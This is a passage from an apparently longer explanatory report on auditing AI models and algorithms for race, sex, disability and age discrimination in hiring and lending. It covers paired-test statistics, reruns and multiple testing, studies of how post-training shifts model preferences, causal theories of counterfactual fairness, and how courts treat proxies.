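The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two risks. Among 870 pairs the auditor should see about 87 disagreements, 57 one way and 30 the other, a difference of 26 before rounding. If sex made no difference to the decisions, the difference would vary around zero with a standard deviation of √87, or 9.3, so the auditor reports a gap only when it exceeds 1.96 × 9.3, or about 18. The expected difference of 26 is 0.84 standard deviations above that threshold, so the observed difference will exceed it 80 per cent of the time.

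Smaller gaps take more pairs to detect: about 7,800 for a gap of 1 point, with the same share of disagreements. Pairing still greatly reduces the number of files needed. An auditor who used unmatched files for men and women would need roughly 4,400 of each to detect the 3-point gap if the model passed about half of them.

The formula treats the pairs as independent. Gao and colleagues used each advertisement four times, so they checked their results by resampling whole advertisements, and the results changed little. An auditor who ran one pair a thousand times would learn only about that file, not about applicants in general.

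### Names, labels and context

The auditor can convey the applicant's race or sex with a name or an explicit label. A name is realistic because most CVs have one, but it also suggests age, class and nationality. Whether changing a name changes race at all is a separate question. If the auditor uses only one name per group, they cannot tell an effect of race from an effect of that name. A label such as "Gender: Female" is unambiguous, and disability requires a label or similar statement because names do not convey it. But developers train models to be careful about protected characteristics, so a label may make the model's behaviour unusually cautious.

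Young and Matthews (2026) used both kinds of cue in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* They asked models to rate patients' pain and make decisions about opioids, changing only the patient's race and sex. Their second study covered 17 models in 24 configurations, and none of its 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. They also showed that any difference in pain ratings was smaller than one point on a ten-point scale, but they could not establish a similar limit for opioid decisions. Their first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in those decisions, so finding no gap there is weak evidence that none exists.

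The result of a paired test can also depend on the rest of the prompt. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested six small open-weight models, keeping the candidates' qualifications fixed and varying the job advertisement. Advertisements full of words like "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the recommendation scores of female candidates, and those that mentioned "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-white candidates. Karvonen and Marks likewise found that instructions against bias worked in simple prompts but failed in prompts with realistic hiring details. An audit that uses a bland, invented advertisement may therefore miss bias that the employer's own advertisement would trigger.

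An audit's result can depend on how the test is designed. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports a preregistered test of hiring, lending and medical triage. According to Young and Matthews's summary, none of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and switching between rating and ranking applicants had effects about as large as changing their demographic attributes. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compares ten audit methods on ten frontier models and finds that the methods generally detected bias but disagreed on which models had more of it. A vendor's claim to have the least biased model may therefore depend on which test the vendor chose.

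### Reruns and false alarms

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so two answers to the same prompt can differ. An auditor has to measure this variation before attributing a difference in decisions to the applicant's name.

Raw differences in a paired test can mislead, because a model may also give different answers when the same prompt is repeated. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, a résumé study from November 2026, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues asked models to recommend jobs for male and female versions of the same person. The two lists had few titles in common, which could suggest stereotyping. But in a small check on GPT-4o-mini, swapping the sex changed the recommendations no more than repeating the prompt did. On a scale where 1 means identical, the male and female lists overlapped by 0.527, and two lists from the same prompt overlapped by 0.517.

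Running many tests is a second source of false alarms. An auditor who runs twenty independent tests at the 5 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm even if the model treats everyone alike. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. With fourteen models, the threshold falls to 0.36 per cent, and two of the nine pro-Black gaps that Gao and colleagues found no longer pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the results by *p*-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme by chance, and compares the smallest with 5 per cent divided by the number of tests, the second smallest with twice that, and so on. Every result up to the last one that passes counts as a finding, and on average no more than about 5 per cent of the findings should be false.

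Correcting for multiple testing can remove most of an audit's apparent findings. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests the actions AI agents take, 4 of 34 results remained significant after correction. A deployer that reports only one test that found no disparity, or a plaintiff who reports only one that found a disparity, should have to say how many other tests they ran.

### What post-training changes

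The most detailed evidence on where these preferences come from is a study of hiring decisions by 29 models. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) covered 177 occupations, which account for nearly half of American employment. For each occupation, they generated résumés for 100 candidates with realistic education, experience, grades and skills. Each résumé came in eight versions, one for every combination of male or female, white or Black, and disabled or not. A block of personal details stated these attributes outright. Each model then chose between the résumés of two different candidates 400 times per occupation, for more than two million choices in total.

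The two candidates in each choice differed in qualifications as well as in labels, so this is a looser design than a straight swap. Wang and colleagues separated the effects with a regression:

log odds of choosing the first candidate = *β*₁ × (female) + *β*₂ × (Black) + *β*₃ × (disabled) + terms for qualifications and order,

where each term is the difference between the two candidates. Because every résumé existed in all eight versions and the researchers drew the pairs at random, the better résumés did not systematically go to one group.

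Nine of the models were base models, trained only to predict text. The other twenty were instruction-tuned, meaning that their developers had trained them further to follow instructions and behave as intended. This stage is called post-training. The researchers also compared ten instruction-tuned models with their base versions.

| Effect on log odds | Base models | Instruction-tuned models | Added by post-training, matched models |
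|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.026 | +0.119 | +0.101 |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.079 | +0.077 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.066 | −0.053 |
| One more year of education | +0.021 | +0.122 | +0.075 |

The coefficient of 0.119 for being female multiplies the odds of selection by 1.13, so instruction-tuned models chose a woman 13 per cent more often than an otherwise identical man, or about 53 times in 100 when the two competed directly. Being female raised the odds about as much as an extra year of education. The models chose Black candidates 8 per cent more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6 per cent less often than non-disabled ones. Every instruction-tuned model favoured women and all but two favoured Black candidates, but disability helped candidates with some models and hurt them with others.

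These preferences differ from those of human employers. In the field experiments that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, equally qualified Black applicants received 32 per cent fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41 per cent fewer, while women did slightly better than men. The models instead favoured Black applicants, greatly reduced the gap for disabled applicants and increased the advantage for women. Under *Ames*, a man who loses an interview because a model prefers women has the same claim as a woman in the opposite position.

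In the matched models, post-training increased the advantage of women by 396 per cent, the advantage of Black candidates by 413 per cent and the penalty for disability by 152 per cent. Much of this change probably reflects models learning to do the task at all, because base models barely responded to anything in the résumés and post-training also increased the weight of every qualification, by between 235 and 352 per cent. The advantages of women and Black candidates grew somewhat more than the weight of any qualification. The disability penalty grew less, so disability came to matter less relative to qualifications, although its absolute effect on the odds more than doubled.

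The averages also don't show how much results vary between files. Instruction-tuned models gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates extra credit for the same general skills. But when a résumé listed no work experience, the disability penalty rose from about 0.07 to 0.12. An employer that hires mainly school-leavers could therefore see a larger penalty than the average, and would need to test résumés like the ones it receives.

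Wang and colleagues then looked for an explanation in the training data and inside the networks. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, was the only model family in the study with fully open training data. Of about 110,000 post-training examples on safety, 5.8 per cent mentioned gender, 5.1 per cent race and 4.6 per cent disability. The differences were larger among examples that argued for a group's equal standing. Disability had 34 per cent fewer of these than gender and 40 per cent fewer than race.

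To examine the network, the researchers started with two candidates who were both male, white and not disabled, and changed one label on the first. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers. They recorded these numbers at the last word of the prompt, with and without the change, and subtracted one list from the other. They measured how far the difference pointed towards the answer "1", which picks the first candidate, and away from "2". They averaged this measurement over 1,770 pairs of candidates and compared the instruction-tuned network with its base version.

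In the larger Olmo 3 model, the early layers showed almost no shift. By the last layer, post-training had moved the female label 0.27 and the Black label 0.44 towards selection, and the disabled label 0.08 away from it. Averaged over all layers, the shifts towards selection were 0.09 for the female label, 0.18 for the Black label and 0.05 for the disabled label, which again ranked lowest. The disabled label also ranked lowest in two other models.

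A measurement at the model's last layer largely repeats what the choices already showed, because that layer feeds almost directly into the answer. Measurements at earlier layers are more informative, but the researchers only read the values and did not alter them to see whether the decision changed. The link to the training data is based on three groups in one family of models, and many other things could explain why disability came last.

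### Why studies disagree on direction

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, also found a preference for women, but only in decisions where being chosen was welcome, such as a promotion or a mortgage. Twenty models chose between a man and a woman in twelve such situations and in twelve where being chosen was unwelcome, such as a layoff or an eviction. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the sexes swapped the second time. Models picked the woman in 56.4 per cent of the welcome cases. In the unwelcome cases the split was close to even, with the man picked 51.3 per cent of the time.

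Removing the gender field but leaving the names reduced the first figure only to 54.1 per cent. The models evidently inferred sex from the names, so a lender that deletes only the field leaves the information available to the model. Ethnicity made little difference in either kind of case. The order of the candidates mattered about as much as sex, since models chose whoever came first in 57.2 per cent of the welcome cases. An auditor who always listed the woman first could confuse the two effects.

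Keita and colleagues found the opposite preference when they asked models to estimate salaries. They took 2,484 anonymous résumés and made twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, keeping work history, education and skills the same. Five older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated salaries both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training. The male versions got a higher average salary in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0 to 2.8 per cent. The expert role did not consistently narrow the gap.

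The male and female versions also differed in wording. The researchers had described the men with words like "decisive" and the women with words like "empathetic", as real references often do. To separate the effect of wording from that of sex, they took 300 résumés and gave some men the female wording and some women the male wording. The male wording raised the estimate in every model and both roles. With the wording fixed, a male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of four models in the ordinary role, by 1.2 to 1.5 per cent, and in one of four in the expert role. Where this effect of sex was detectable, it made up between a third and three fifths of the total gap.

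Legally, paying a man more because of his name and title is disparate treatment. If the higher pay is a response to "decisive", a permitted word that correlates with sex, a court would have to ask whether the word was a proxy for sex. An audit that reported only the total gap would have combined the two effects.

The same model can also favour women when hiring and men when setting pay. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked seven models from around 2023 three questions about identical résumés. On average the models were about 14 per cent more likely to hire women, and they usually rated women as better qualified, but most offered women less money. Both results can be correct because hiring and pay are different decisions, so an employer that uses a model for both needs to test both.

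Results for age are less favourable to the groups that employers have traditionally disadvantaged. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared base and post-trained versions of ten open models, signalling age through graduation year and running each case twenty times, half of them with the order reversed. Post-trained models were 3.6 per cent less likely than their base versions to call back applicants over 45, and eight of the ten moved in that direction. Post-training therefore does not always make models favour protected groups, and the direction of its effect for one characteristic, task and model gives little indication of the direction for others.

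### Tests of current models

Most of these audits used models that companies have since replaced. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, November 2026) tested two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. The models scored 572 real CVs for eleven jobs against seven fixed criteria, such as required skills and experience. The researchers added one line to each CV, either a name or an explicit statement of gender, ethnicity or region of origin. The added line had no significant effect on either model's scores or ranks, and the average differences between groups were at most about a third of a point out of 100.

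Individual results were much less steady. When the researchers ran the unchanged CVs seven times, about 18 per cent of GPT-6.1 Sol's top five candidates dropped out of the shortlist in a typical run, as did about 30 per cent of GPT-6 Luna's. Adding a name changed the shortlists by a similar or smaller amount. This comparison slightly favours the models, because a rerun rescored every CV while the name test rescored only one. Comparing one group's names with another's is a better check. With GPT-6.1 Sol, 10.2 per cent of the top candidates dropped out when given a white name and 6.5 per cent when given a Black name, which gives no sign of a preference for white applicants.

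The study also included JEV, a cheaper model that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. The researchers found significant demographic effects in JEV, though none larger than 0.37 points. Its bias may be no worse than that of the GPT models. JEV gives almost the same answer every time, which makes small effects easier to detect, and an effect of the same size could be missed in a model whose answers vary more.

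These results are encouraging for employers using similar models, but they are narrow. Ul Haq and colleagues did not test age or disability, where other audits found penalties. They used only two names per group, taken from lists written by GPT-6 Luna, and tested no current model from Anthropic or Google. The fixed criteria may also leave less room for bias than an open request to pick the best candidate.

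### From a pattern to one refusal

A rejected applicant wants to know about one decision, but an audit of many files describes a model's general behaviour. If the model always gives the same answer to the same file, a single swap is enough to show whether the swapped attribute affected the decision, as it was for model B in the segregated town. If the model answers partly at random, even unlimited reruns of the applicant's file may not show this.

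Suppose a lender's model refused an applicant, and an investigator reruns her file many times. The model refuses it in 54 per cent of runs with her own name and 42 per cent with another. The name affects her chances, but how likely is it that her name was necessary for the refusal she received, meaning that she would have got the loan under the other name?

Jin Tian and Judea Pearl published bounds for this probability in 2000. To derive them, imagine that the random draws in each run are fixed in advance, so that the run has a definite result under each name. Let *a* be the share of runs that end in refusal under both names, *b* the share that end in refusal only under her own name, and *c* the share that end in refusal only under the other name. Then

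*a* + *b* = 0.54 and *a* + *c* = 0.42.

Subtracting gives *b* − *c* = 0.12. Since *c* cannot be negative, *b* is at least 0.12. Since *a* cannot be negative, *b* is at most 0.54. Her refusal was one of the 54 per cent, so the probability that the name was necessary is *b*/0.54. It lies between 0.12/0.54, or 22 per cent, and 0.54/0.54, or 100 per cent. (In other cases the upper bound can be lower, because *b* also cannot exceed the share of runs that end in approval under the other name. Here that share is 58 per cent, so it makes no difference.)

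Both extremes fit the evidence perfectly:

| Result of 100 runs | Name necessary as rarely as possible | Name necessary as often as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal under both names | 42 | 0 |
| Refusal only under her own name | 12 | 54 |
| Refusal only under the other name | 0 | 42 |
| Approval under both names | 46 | 4 |

Each column has 54 refusals under her own name and 42 under the other name. More reruns would make those totals more precise but would not show which column is right.

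The calculation requires that the two versions of the file differ only in the name and that the random draws in the original run were independent of her name. The reruns must also use the same model, instructions and settings as the original decision, which is impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model, as OpenAI has done with GPT-3.5. Finally, the percentages must be exact. With 1,000 runs per name, sampling error alone would put the lower bound anywhere from about 15 to 29 per cent.

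If we also assumed that the other name never turned an approval into a refusal, *c* would be zero and the answer would be exactly 22 per cent. But that assumption is hard to justify for a language model. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, Gemma 4 had 193 disagreements in the less common direction, and every other model had hundreds.

Replaying the original run with the same random numbers and only the name changed is a sensible way to reduce noise, and Young and Matthews paired their comparisons in this way. For a single refusal, though, the result can depend on an arbitrary detail of the software. Suppose the program draws a number between 0 and 1 to choose between "refuse" and "approve". If it always lists "refuse" first, it refuses when the number is below 0.54 under the applicant's own name and below 0.42 under the other. Changing the name would then turn her refusal into an approval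 only for numbers between 0.42 and 0.54, which are 22 per cent of the numbers that refuse her. If the program instead lists the likelier option first, "refuse" comes first under her name, but "approve" comes first under the other and covers every number below 0.58. Every number that refuses her would then lead to approval under the other name, so the figure becomes 100 per cent, even though the refusal rate under each name is unchanged.

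Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, and a range from 22 to 100 per cent is too wide to settle that. The lower bound passes 50 per cent only when the refusal rate under the applicant's own name is more than double the rate under the other name. With a rate of 54 per cent under her own name, the other rate would have to be below 27 per cent. The motivating-factor rule for employment requires less, and a rejected job applicant with the same figures could argue that her name played a part by raising the chance of rejection. A average gap of a few points can also hide very large gaps in individual files, so the applicant's own file is worth rerunning even when a general audit has found almost nothing.

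## Proxies, and what it means to change a person's race or sex

In the segregated town, both models refuse the applicant who earns enough to repay, belongs to the protected group and lives in its part of town. An investigator who reruns her file can change her group, her neighbourhood or both:

| Change to her file | Model A (uses neighbourhood) | Model B (uses group) |
|---|---|---|
| Group only | refuses | approves |
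| Neighbourhood only | approves | refuses |
| Group and neighbourhood | approves | approves |

The first two changes produce files that match nobody in the town. If this applicant had been born into the other group, she would have lived elsewhere, and both models would have approved her. So whether model A refused her because of her group depends on whether we imagine her with a different entry in one field or with a different life up to the day she applied.

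American courts usually describe the narrower change. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), a federal appeals court asked what the employer would have done if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. According to a 2019 essay in Phenomenal World, Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, cites the court's wording to support his own account of discrimination.

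Judges can still disagree about what "everything else" includes. In *Bostock*, the majority compared a man attracted to men with a woman attracted to men and thought they differed only in sex. Justice Alito objected in dissent that they also differed in sexual orientation. If the comparison is between a gay man and a lesbian, an employer who fires both has treated them alike. The outcome depended on whether attraction to men or sexual orientation was held fixed when the employee's sex was changed.

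### Whether race and sex can be changed alone

Statisticians define the effect of a treatment as the difference between two outcomes for the same person, such as a patient's blood pressure with and without a drug. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a professor of law and sociology at Yale, argues that race does not fit this definition. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, made up as a white man, gets a free newspaper from a shopkeeper and a $50,000 bank loan without collateral or identification.

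Many statisticians had already pointed out that nobody can change an applicant's race just before a decision. Kohler-Hausmann thinks it makes no sense even to imagine the same person with only their race changed, because race affects where people grow up, which schools they attend and how others interpret what they do. She compares this to asking how being Germany rather than Uruguay affects a country, with its history, language and institutions held fixed.

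The same problem arises with written applications. If a researcher gives a Black and a white candidate the same high-school diploma, an employer who knows that segregation left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools may value the two diplomas differently. If both diplomas come from a well-known, mostly white school, the employer may make other assumptions about the Black candidate. Similarly, dressing a man and a woman in identical skirts does not make them equivalent candidates, because an employer may interpret the skirt differently on each.

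Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the argument to causal diagrams, which draw causes as arrows between variables. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female ones, but there was no such gap within departments. The overall gap arose because women more often applied to departments with few places. Pearl's diagram has one arrow directly from sex to admission and a second path through choice of department. He treats the direct arrow as intentional discrimination, which an analyst measures by holding the department fixed and changing the applicant's sex.

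This calculation assumes modularity, meaning that each arrow represents a separate mechanism, so changing one leaves the others unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that some of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social category. They compare sex to being Catholic. Believing in the resurrection and going to Mass are part of what makes someone Catholic, rather than effects of being Catholic. If every Catholic started going to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing. Similarly, they argue, the association of mathematics with men is part of what it currently means to be a man or a woman.

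They also describe an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but society does not treat people differently by their earlobes, so it is not the kind of wrong discrimination law exists to prevent. They argue that if the law prohibits sex discrimination because of what sex means socially, there is no reason to run a test that removes those meanings.

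On this view, living in one part of the segregated town may be part of what it means to belong to the group there. If so, changing only the group field is not a neutral test, because the investigator has already assumed that neighbourhood is separate from group membership.

### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), the law professor James Greiner and the statistician Donald Rubin proposed a way around this problem, which is to study the effect of a perceived trait instead of the actual one. Nobody can change an applicant's race, but a researcher can change what an employer believes it to be. The researcher can then compare what the employer does under each belief, without asking how the applicant's life would have differed with another race.

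An analyst has to specify when the change in race or sex occurs. Greiner, in *Timing Is Everything*, suggests the moment when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. The analyst can hold fixed whatever happened before that moment, but later facts may result from that perception. Kohler-Hausmann describes a federal case about whether a North Carolina sheriff's deputies discriminated against Hispanic drivers. The judge complained that the government's expert, who analysed 20,059 records of traffic stops, had not controlled for factors such as how drivers behaved towards the deputies. But a driver's behaviour after the deputy has approached may be a reaction to how the deputy treated them, which would make it a tainted variable. Similarly, when hiring software works in stages, an auditor has to change the name before the first stage that reads it and then rerun every stage.

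Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived* that shifting from race to perceived race is not enough. Studies have found that people who read a typically Black name also form beliefs about the person's income and criminal record. If those beliefs are part of perceiving race, a researcher who gives both candidates the same clean record removes part of the effect. A researcher who treats the beliefs as separate needs to justify doing so. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that researchers often make this choice based on what they consider unfair, then present the result as purely statistical.

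Greiner and Rubin's reply shows that the test makes sense. The test works even better for software than for people, because an investigator can give a model two files that differ in only one line. Any difference in its output is then a fact about the model, whatever race turns out to be. Kohler-Hausmann regards audit studies as valuable evidence, but thinks they are convincing because most people agree that candidates with the credentials used in those studies deserve the same treatment. She is right on the narrower point that somebody has to decide which differences should not matter.

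The law has already made some of these decisions. In *Manhart*, the pension case, an accurate belief about women's lifespans was no defence. So if a model sees a Black name and infers that the candidate's school was poor, the employer cannot defend the lower score by calling it a judgment about schools, because the inference is part of the effect of race. The law is much less clear about a model that responds to the school or the neighbourhood without using race.

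*Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) takes a middle position, treating race as a set of elements, some of which a researcher can study separately. An auditor could change the name, the dialect and the address one at a time and report the effect of each. The auditor would not need a theory of race to report that a name lowered the score by two points, but would need one to call that race discrimination.

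### Counterfactual fairness

Some computer scientists prefer the broader change, in which the group changes and everything that follows from it changes too. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave this idea a formal definition. Write *D*(*g*) for the decision an applicant would have received if her group had been *g*, after recalculating everything that group affects. A model is counterfactually fair to an applicant with file *x* and group 1 if, for each possible decision *d*,

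P(*D*(1) = *d* | *x*, *G* = 1) = P(*D*(0) = *d* | *x*, *G* = 1).

The calculation has three steps. First, the analyst uses the real file to infer the applicant's background, meaning whatever affects her file apart from her group. The analyst then changes the group while keeping that background fixed, and finally recalculates the rest of the file and runs the model. For the refused applicant, the background includes her income, which is independent of group in this town. Changing *G* from 1 to 0 changes *Z* from 1 to 0, and both models approve her. Neither model is therefore counterfactually fair, though one that used only income would be.

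The definition is harder to apply in a less segregated town. Suppose 90 per cent of the group live in the district, as do 30 per cent of the other group. We want the probability that a group member who lives there would have lived elsewhere if she had belonged to the other group. The reasoning is the same as for the borrower whose refusal might have depended on her name. Out of every 100 group members, at least 90 − 30 = 60 live in the district only because of their group. The number cannot exceed 70, because only 70 per cent of the other group live elsewhere. Since 90 of the 100 live in the district, the probability is between 60/90 and 70/90, or 67 and 78 per cent. More address records would not narrow that range, and even this calculation assumes that nothing else influences both group and address.

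An investigator also cannot rely on the lender's software to make the follow-on changes. Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, imagine a bank that works out from social media which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. Religion affects which holidays people celebrate, but the two are unconnected inputs in the bank's model, so changing the religion field leaves the holidays as they were. Some proxies are not effects of the characteristic even in reality. The religion of an applicant's parents reveals a lot about the applicant's own, but because the parents' religion came first, changing the applicant's would leave it the same under Kusner and colleagues' definition.

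Sonna and Grastien (2025) prove in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI* that a pair like models A and B can be constructed whenever a proxy reveals the protected characteristic. The two models make the same decision about every real person, but changing only the protected field alters a decision by just one of them. Sonna and Grastien therefore propose counting a decision as proxy discrimination if a set of facts is enough to produce it and every real person who fits those facts has the same protected characteristic, even if the facts don't mention that characteristic. Model A fails this test because living in the district is enough for a refusal and everyone there belongs to the group.

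The test depends on knowing which kinds of people exist. The German credit records in Sonna and Grastien's example include no single women borrowing to buy a car, so an explanation that mentions being single and wanting a car loan covers only men. This is probably a gap in the data, since single women do buy cars.

### Permitted and forbidden routes

In most places, group membership affects income through schooling, inheritance and past discrimination. A lender that used income without correcting for this would fail the counterfactual fairness test, though the law generally lets lenders consider income. To address this, an auditor can split the total effect of a characteristic into path-specific effects, then accept some paths and object to others.

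Suppose a hiring model scores candidates by the formula

score = 50 + 2 × (male) + 3 × (years of experience) + 4 × (plays football),

where "male" and "plays football" are each 1 or 0. Men average six years of experience and women five, and 30 per cent of men and 5 per cent of women list football. On average, men score 2 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 6 points more. The direct route contributes 2 points, experience 3 and football 1. An employer could defend the 3 points if the job needs experience, but would struggle to defend the other 3.

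Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, applied this method to language models that screen résumés. They needed invented candidates whose characteristics were correlated as they are in the American population, because swapping names alone cannot show how differences in experience contribute to a gap. They drew sex, race, age, state and education from a census survey and estimated experience from another survey. They chose first names to match sex and age, and surnames to match race. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé, producing 60,884 résumés for five occupations.

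The researchers counted education and experience as permitted routes, and name and address as proxies. Each model scored every candidate from 0 to 100 for suitability. The three résumé formats were plain text, an image of the résumé, and an image with a synthetic photo of the candidate. Testing four models per format across five jobs and two characteristics (sex and race) gave 120 cases.

In 80 of these cases the résumé neither stated the characteristic nor showed a photo. Yu and colleagues still found a direct effect in 49 of them and conclude that the models inferred the characteristic and used it. Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. In 53 of the 120 cases, qualifications and proxies both had detectable effects. In six, the direct and indirect effects roughly cancelled each other out, so an auditor who compared only the average scores would have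 found nothing.

The figure of 49 is hard to interpret because the true direct effect should be zero. If two text résumés have the same name, address, age, education and experience, the rules leave nowhere else for sex or race to appear. The estimate probably reflects detail that the analysis left out. Yu and colleagues merged variables with many values into broader categories, and if these included first names, a name could still reveal sex within its category. The 49 cases are good evidence that the models responded to cues about sex or race, but not that they did so through anything other than names and addresses.

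Some of the other counts are weak evidence. Six cases showed an effect only through qualifications and six only through proxies, but chance would produce about five of each even if none of the effects existed. Yu and colleagues have not yet tried their method on models with a deliberately inserted bias, a test that would show whether it assigns effects to the right routes. Most of the models they tested, such as GPT-4o-mini, are well behind current models.

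Even with a perfect calculation, someone must still decide which routes to permit. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a state government that prefers to hire budget analysts from prestigious universities because those graduates have done best in the past. The preference disadvantages Black applicants. A regulator will find a model that uses this preference fair if they list university rank as an allowed variable, but may find it unfair if they don't. Chockler and Halpern expect employers and lenders to argue for allowed variables much as they now argue for business necessity in disparate impact cases.

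### When a proxy counts as the characteristic

Courts sometimes treat a proxy as equivalent to the characteristic. They did so with state pension age in *James v Eastleigh*, because the statute set it by sex, and with pregnancy in *Dekker* (1990). Most women are not pregnant at any given time, but the European Court of Justice held in *Dekker* that refusing to employ a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since an employer can refuse only women for that reason.

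Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that lawyers have been too quick to treat biased algorithms as cases of indirect discrimination, and that some discriminate directly even if nobody intended it. An experimental Amazon hiring tool, abandoned by 2018, reportedly marked down graduates of two women's colleges. Few women attended those colleges, but, as in *Dekker*, everyone who lost points for attending was a woman. The classification matters because direct discrimination is much harder to justify in British law.

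By this reasoning, model A may discriminate directly, since everyone it refuses for living in the district belongs to the group. A court might hesitate to agree, because segregation is a fact about where people live and not a legal rule like the pension age. If one outsider moved into the district, the match between district and group would no longer be exact, and it would be odd if that turned direct discrimination into indirect discrimination. But British courts have insisted on an exact match, and it is hard to name a lower threshold that isn't arbitrary.

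Under American law, a proxy is less likely to count as the characteristic itself. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company fired a 62-year-old a few weeks before he qualified for a pension, which required ten years' service. Older workers tend to have served longer, but the Supreme Court held that firing someone to avoid paying a pension is not in itself age discrimination, because an employer can consider length of service while ignoring age. The Court added that an employer who assumes that workers near a pension are old, and fires them for that reason, breaks the law. Under the 2026 credit rule, it also matters why someone chose the proxy.

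This distinction is hard to apply to a model that learned its own criteria. Nobody chose the women's colleges as a criterion. The model may have learned that their graduates were women and marked them down for that, or it may have learned only that the company had rarely hired from those colleges. *Hazen Paper* would treat these two cases differently, even though the scores could be identical. Under the *Dekker* approach, the difference would not matter.

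### Measuring how much a feature reveals

Lenders need a practical way to decide which features are proxies, and *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes one. Sharma works for Upstart, an American company that runs an AI lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

The test divides a feature's values into regions, such as bands of income or individual postcodes. The analyst calculates the share of people in each region who belong to a protected group, and flags the feature if the highest share reaches a threshold. Sharma uses the highest share because an average can hide a rare but revealing value, such as attendance at a women's college. In one simulation, a value shared by only one person in a hundred raised the probability of group membership from 20 to about 85 per cent, but the feature's overall correlation with the group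 was 0.18.

The threshold is

*T* = *Bπ* / (1 − *π* + *Bπ*),

where *π* is the group's share of all applicants and *B* is the strength of evidence that the lender requires. *B* is a ratio: how many times more common the region's values are among group members than among everyone else. The formula comes from Bayes' rule, by which the odds of membership after seeing the feature equal *B* times the odds before.

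Suppose a group makes up 20 per cent of applicants and the lender sets *B* at 19. The odds of membership start at 1 to 4, and the evidence raises them to 19 to 4, so the threshold is 19/23, or 82.6 per cent. A flat threshold of 95 per cent for every group would require much stronger evidence for small groups than for large ones. To flag a proxy, the evidence would have to multiply the odds by 614 for a group with 3 per cent of applicants, but only by 4.75 for a group with 80 per cent.

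The result depends largely on the choice of *B*. In the less segregated town, 90 per cent of the group and 30 per cent of others live in the district, so living there is three times as common among group members. If half of all applicants belong to the group, its share of the district is 75 per cent. When *B* is 3, the threshold is also 75 per cent, so the test flags neighbourhood. When *B* is 19, the threshold is 95 per cent, and neighbourhood passes easily.

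Sharma's example from real data is just as sensitive to the choice of *B*. In a 2018 sample of Californians, 11.7 per cent belonged to the census category "some other race". Among people without a high-school diploma, the share was at least 29 per cent after allowing for sampling error. Education therefore counts as a proxy when *B* is 3, which sets the threshold at 28 per cent, but it would fall far short if *B* were 19, which would raise the threshold to about 72 per cent. Sharma leaves the choice to the lender and suggests comparing features with ones the industry already accepts, such as credit scores. A regulator may not want the company under examination to make that choice.

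Lenders usually delete a feature they identify as a proxy. Sharma instead uses the applicant's other features to adjust the proxy's values so that they reveal less about group membership. In the Californian data, one version of this method kept 51 to 89 per cent of the accuracy that education had added to a prediction of income, depending on the strength of the adjustment. Developing the adjustment requires data on race, though applying it does not. Sharma acknowledges that the method's legality is unsettled.

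The test also measures only what a feature could reveal. A flagged feature might barely affect the model's decisions, so the lender still has to check whether the model relies on it. If the lender has only estimates of race, the measured shares move towards the average, which can hide a proxy. In Sharma's example, a region with a true share of 95 per cent appears to have 86 per cent. Sharma shows how to lower the threshold to compensate, but this correction fails for postcodes if the lender used addresses to estimate race.

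Sharma tests one feature at a time. As Sharma explains, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) distinguish simple proxies, where one feature reveals the characteristic, from complex proxies, where several features reveal it together. An example adapted from Chockler and Halpern shows how Sharma's test can miss a complex proxy. Suppose half of men and half of women own a pet, and half of each earn a high salary. Neither fact alone reveals anything about sex. Suppose also that every man with a high salary owns a pet and no other man does, but that among women, pet ownership is unrelated to salary. Anyone with a high salary and no pet must be a woman.

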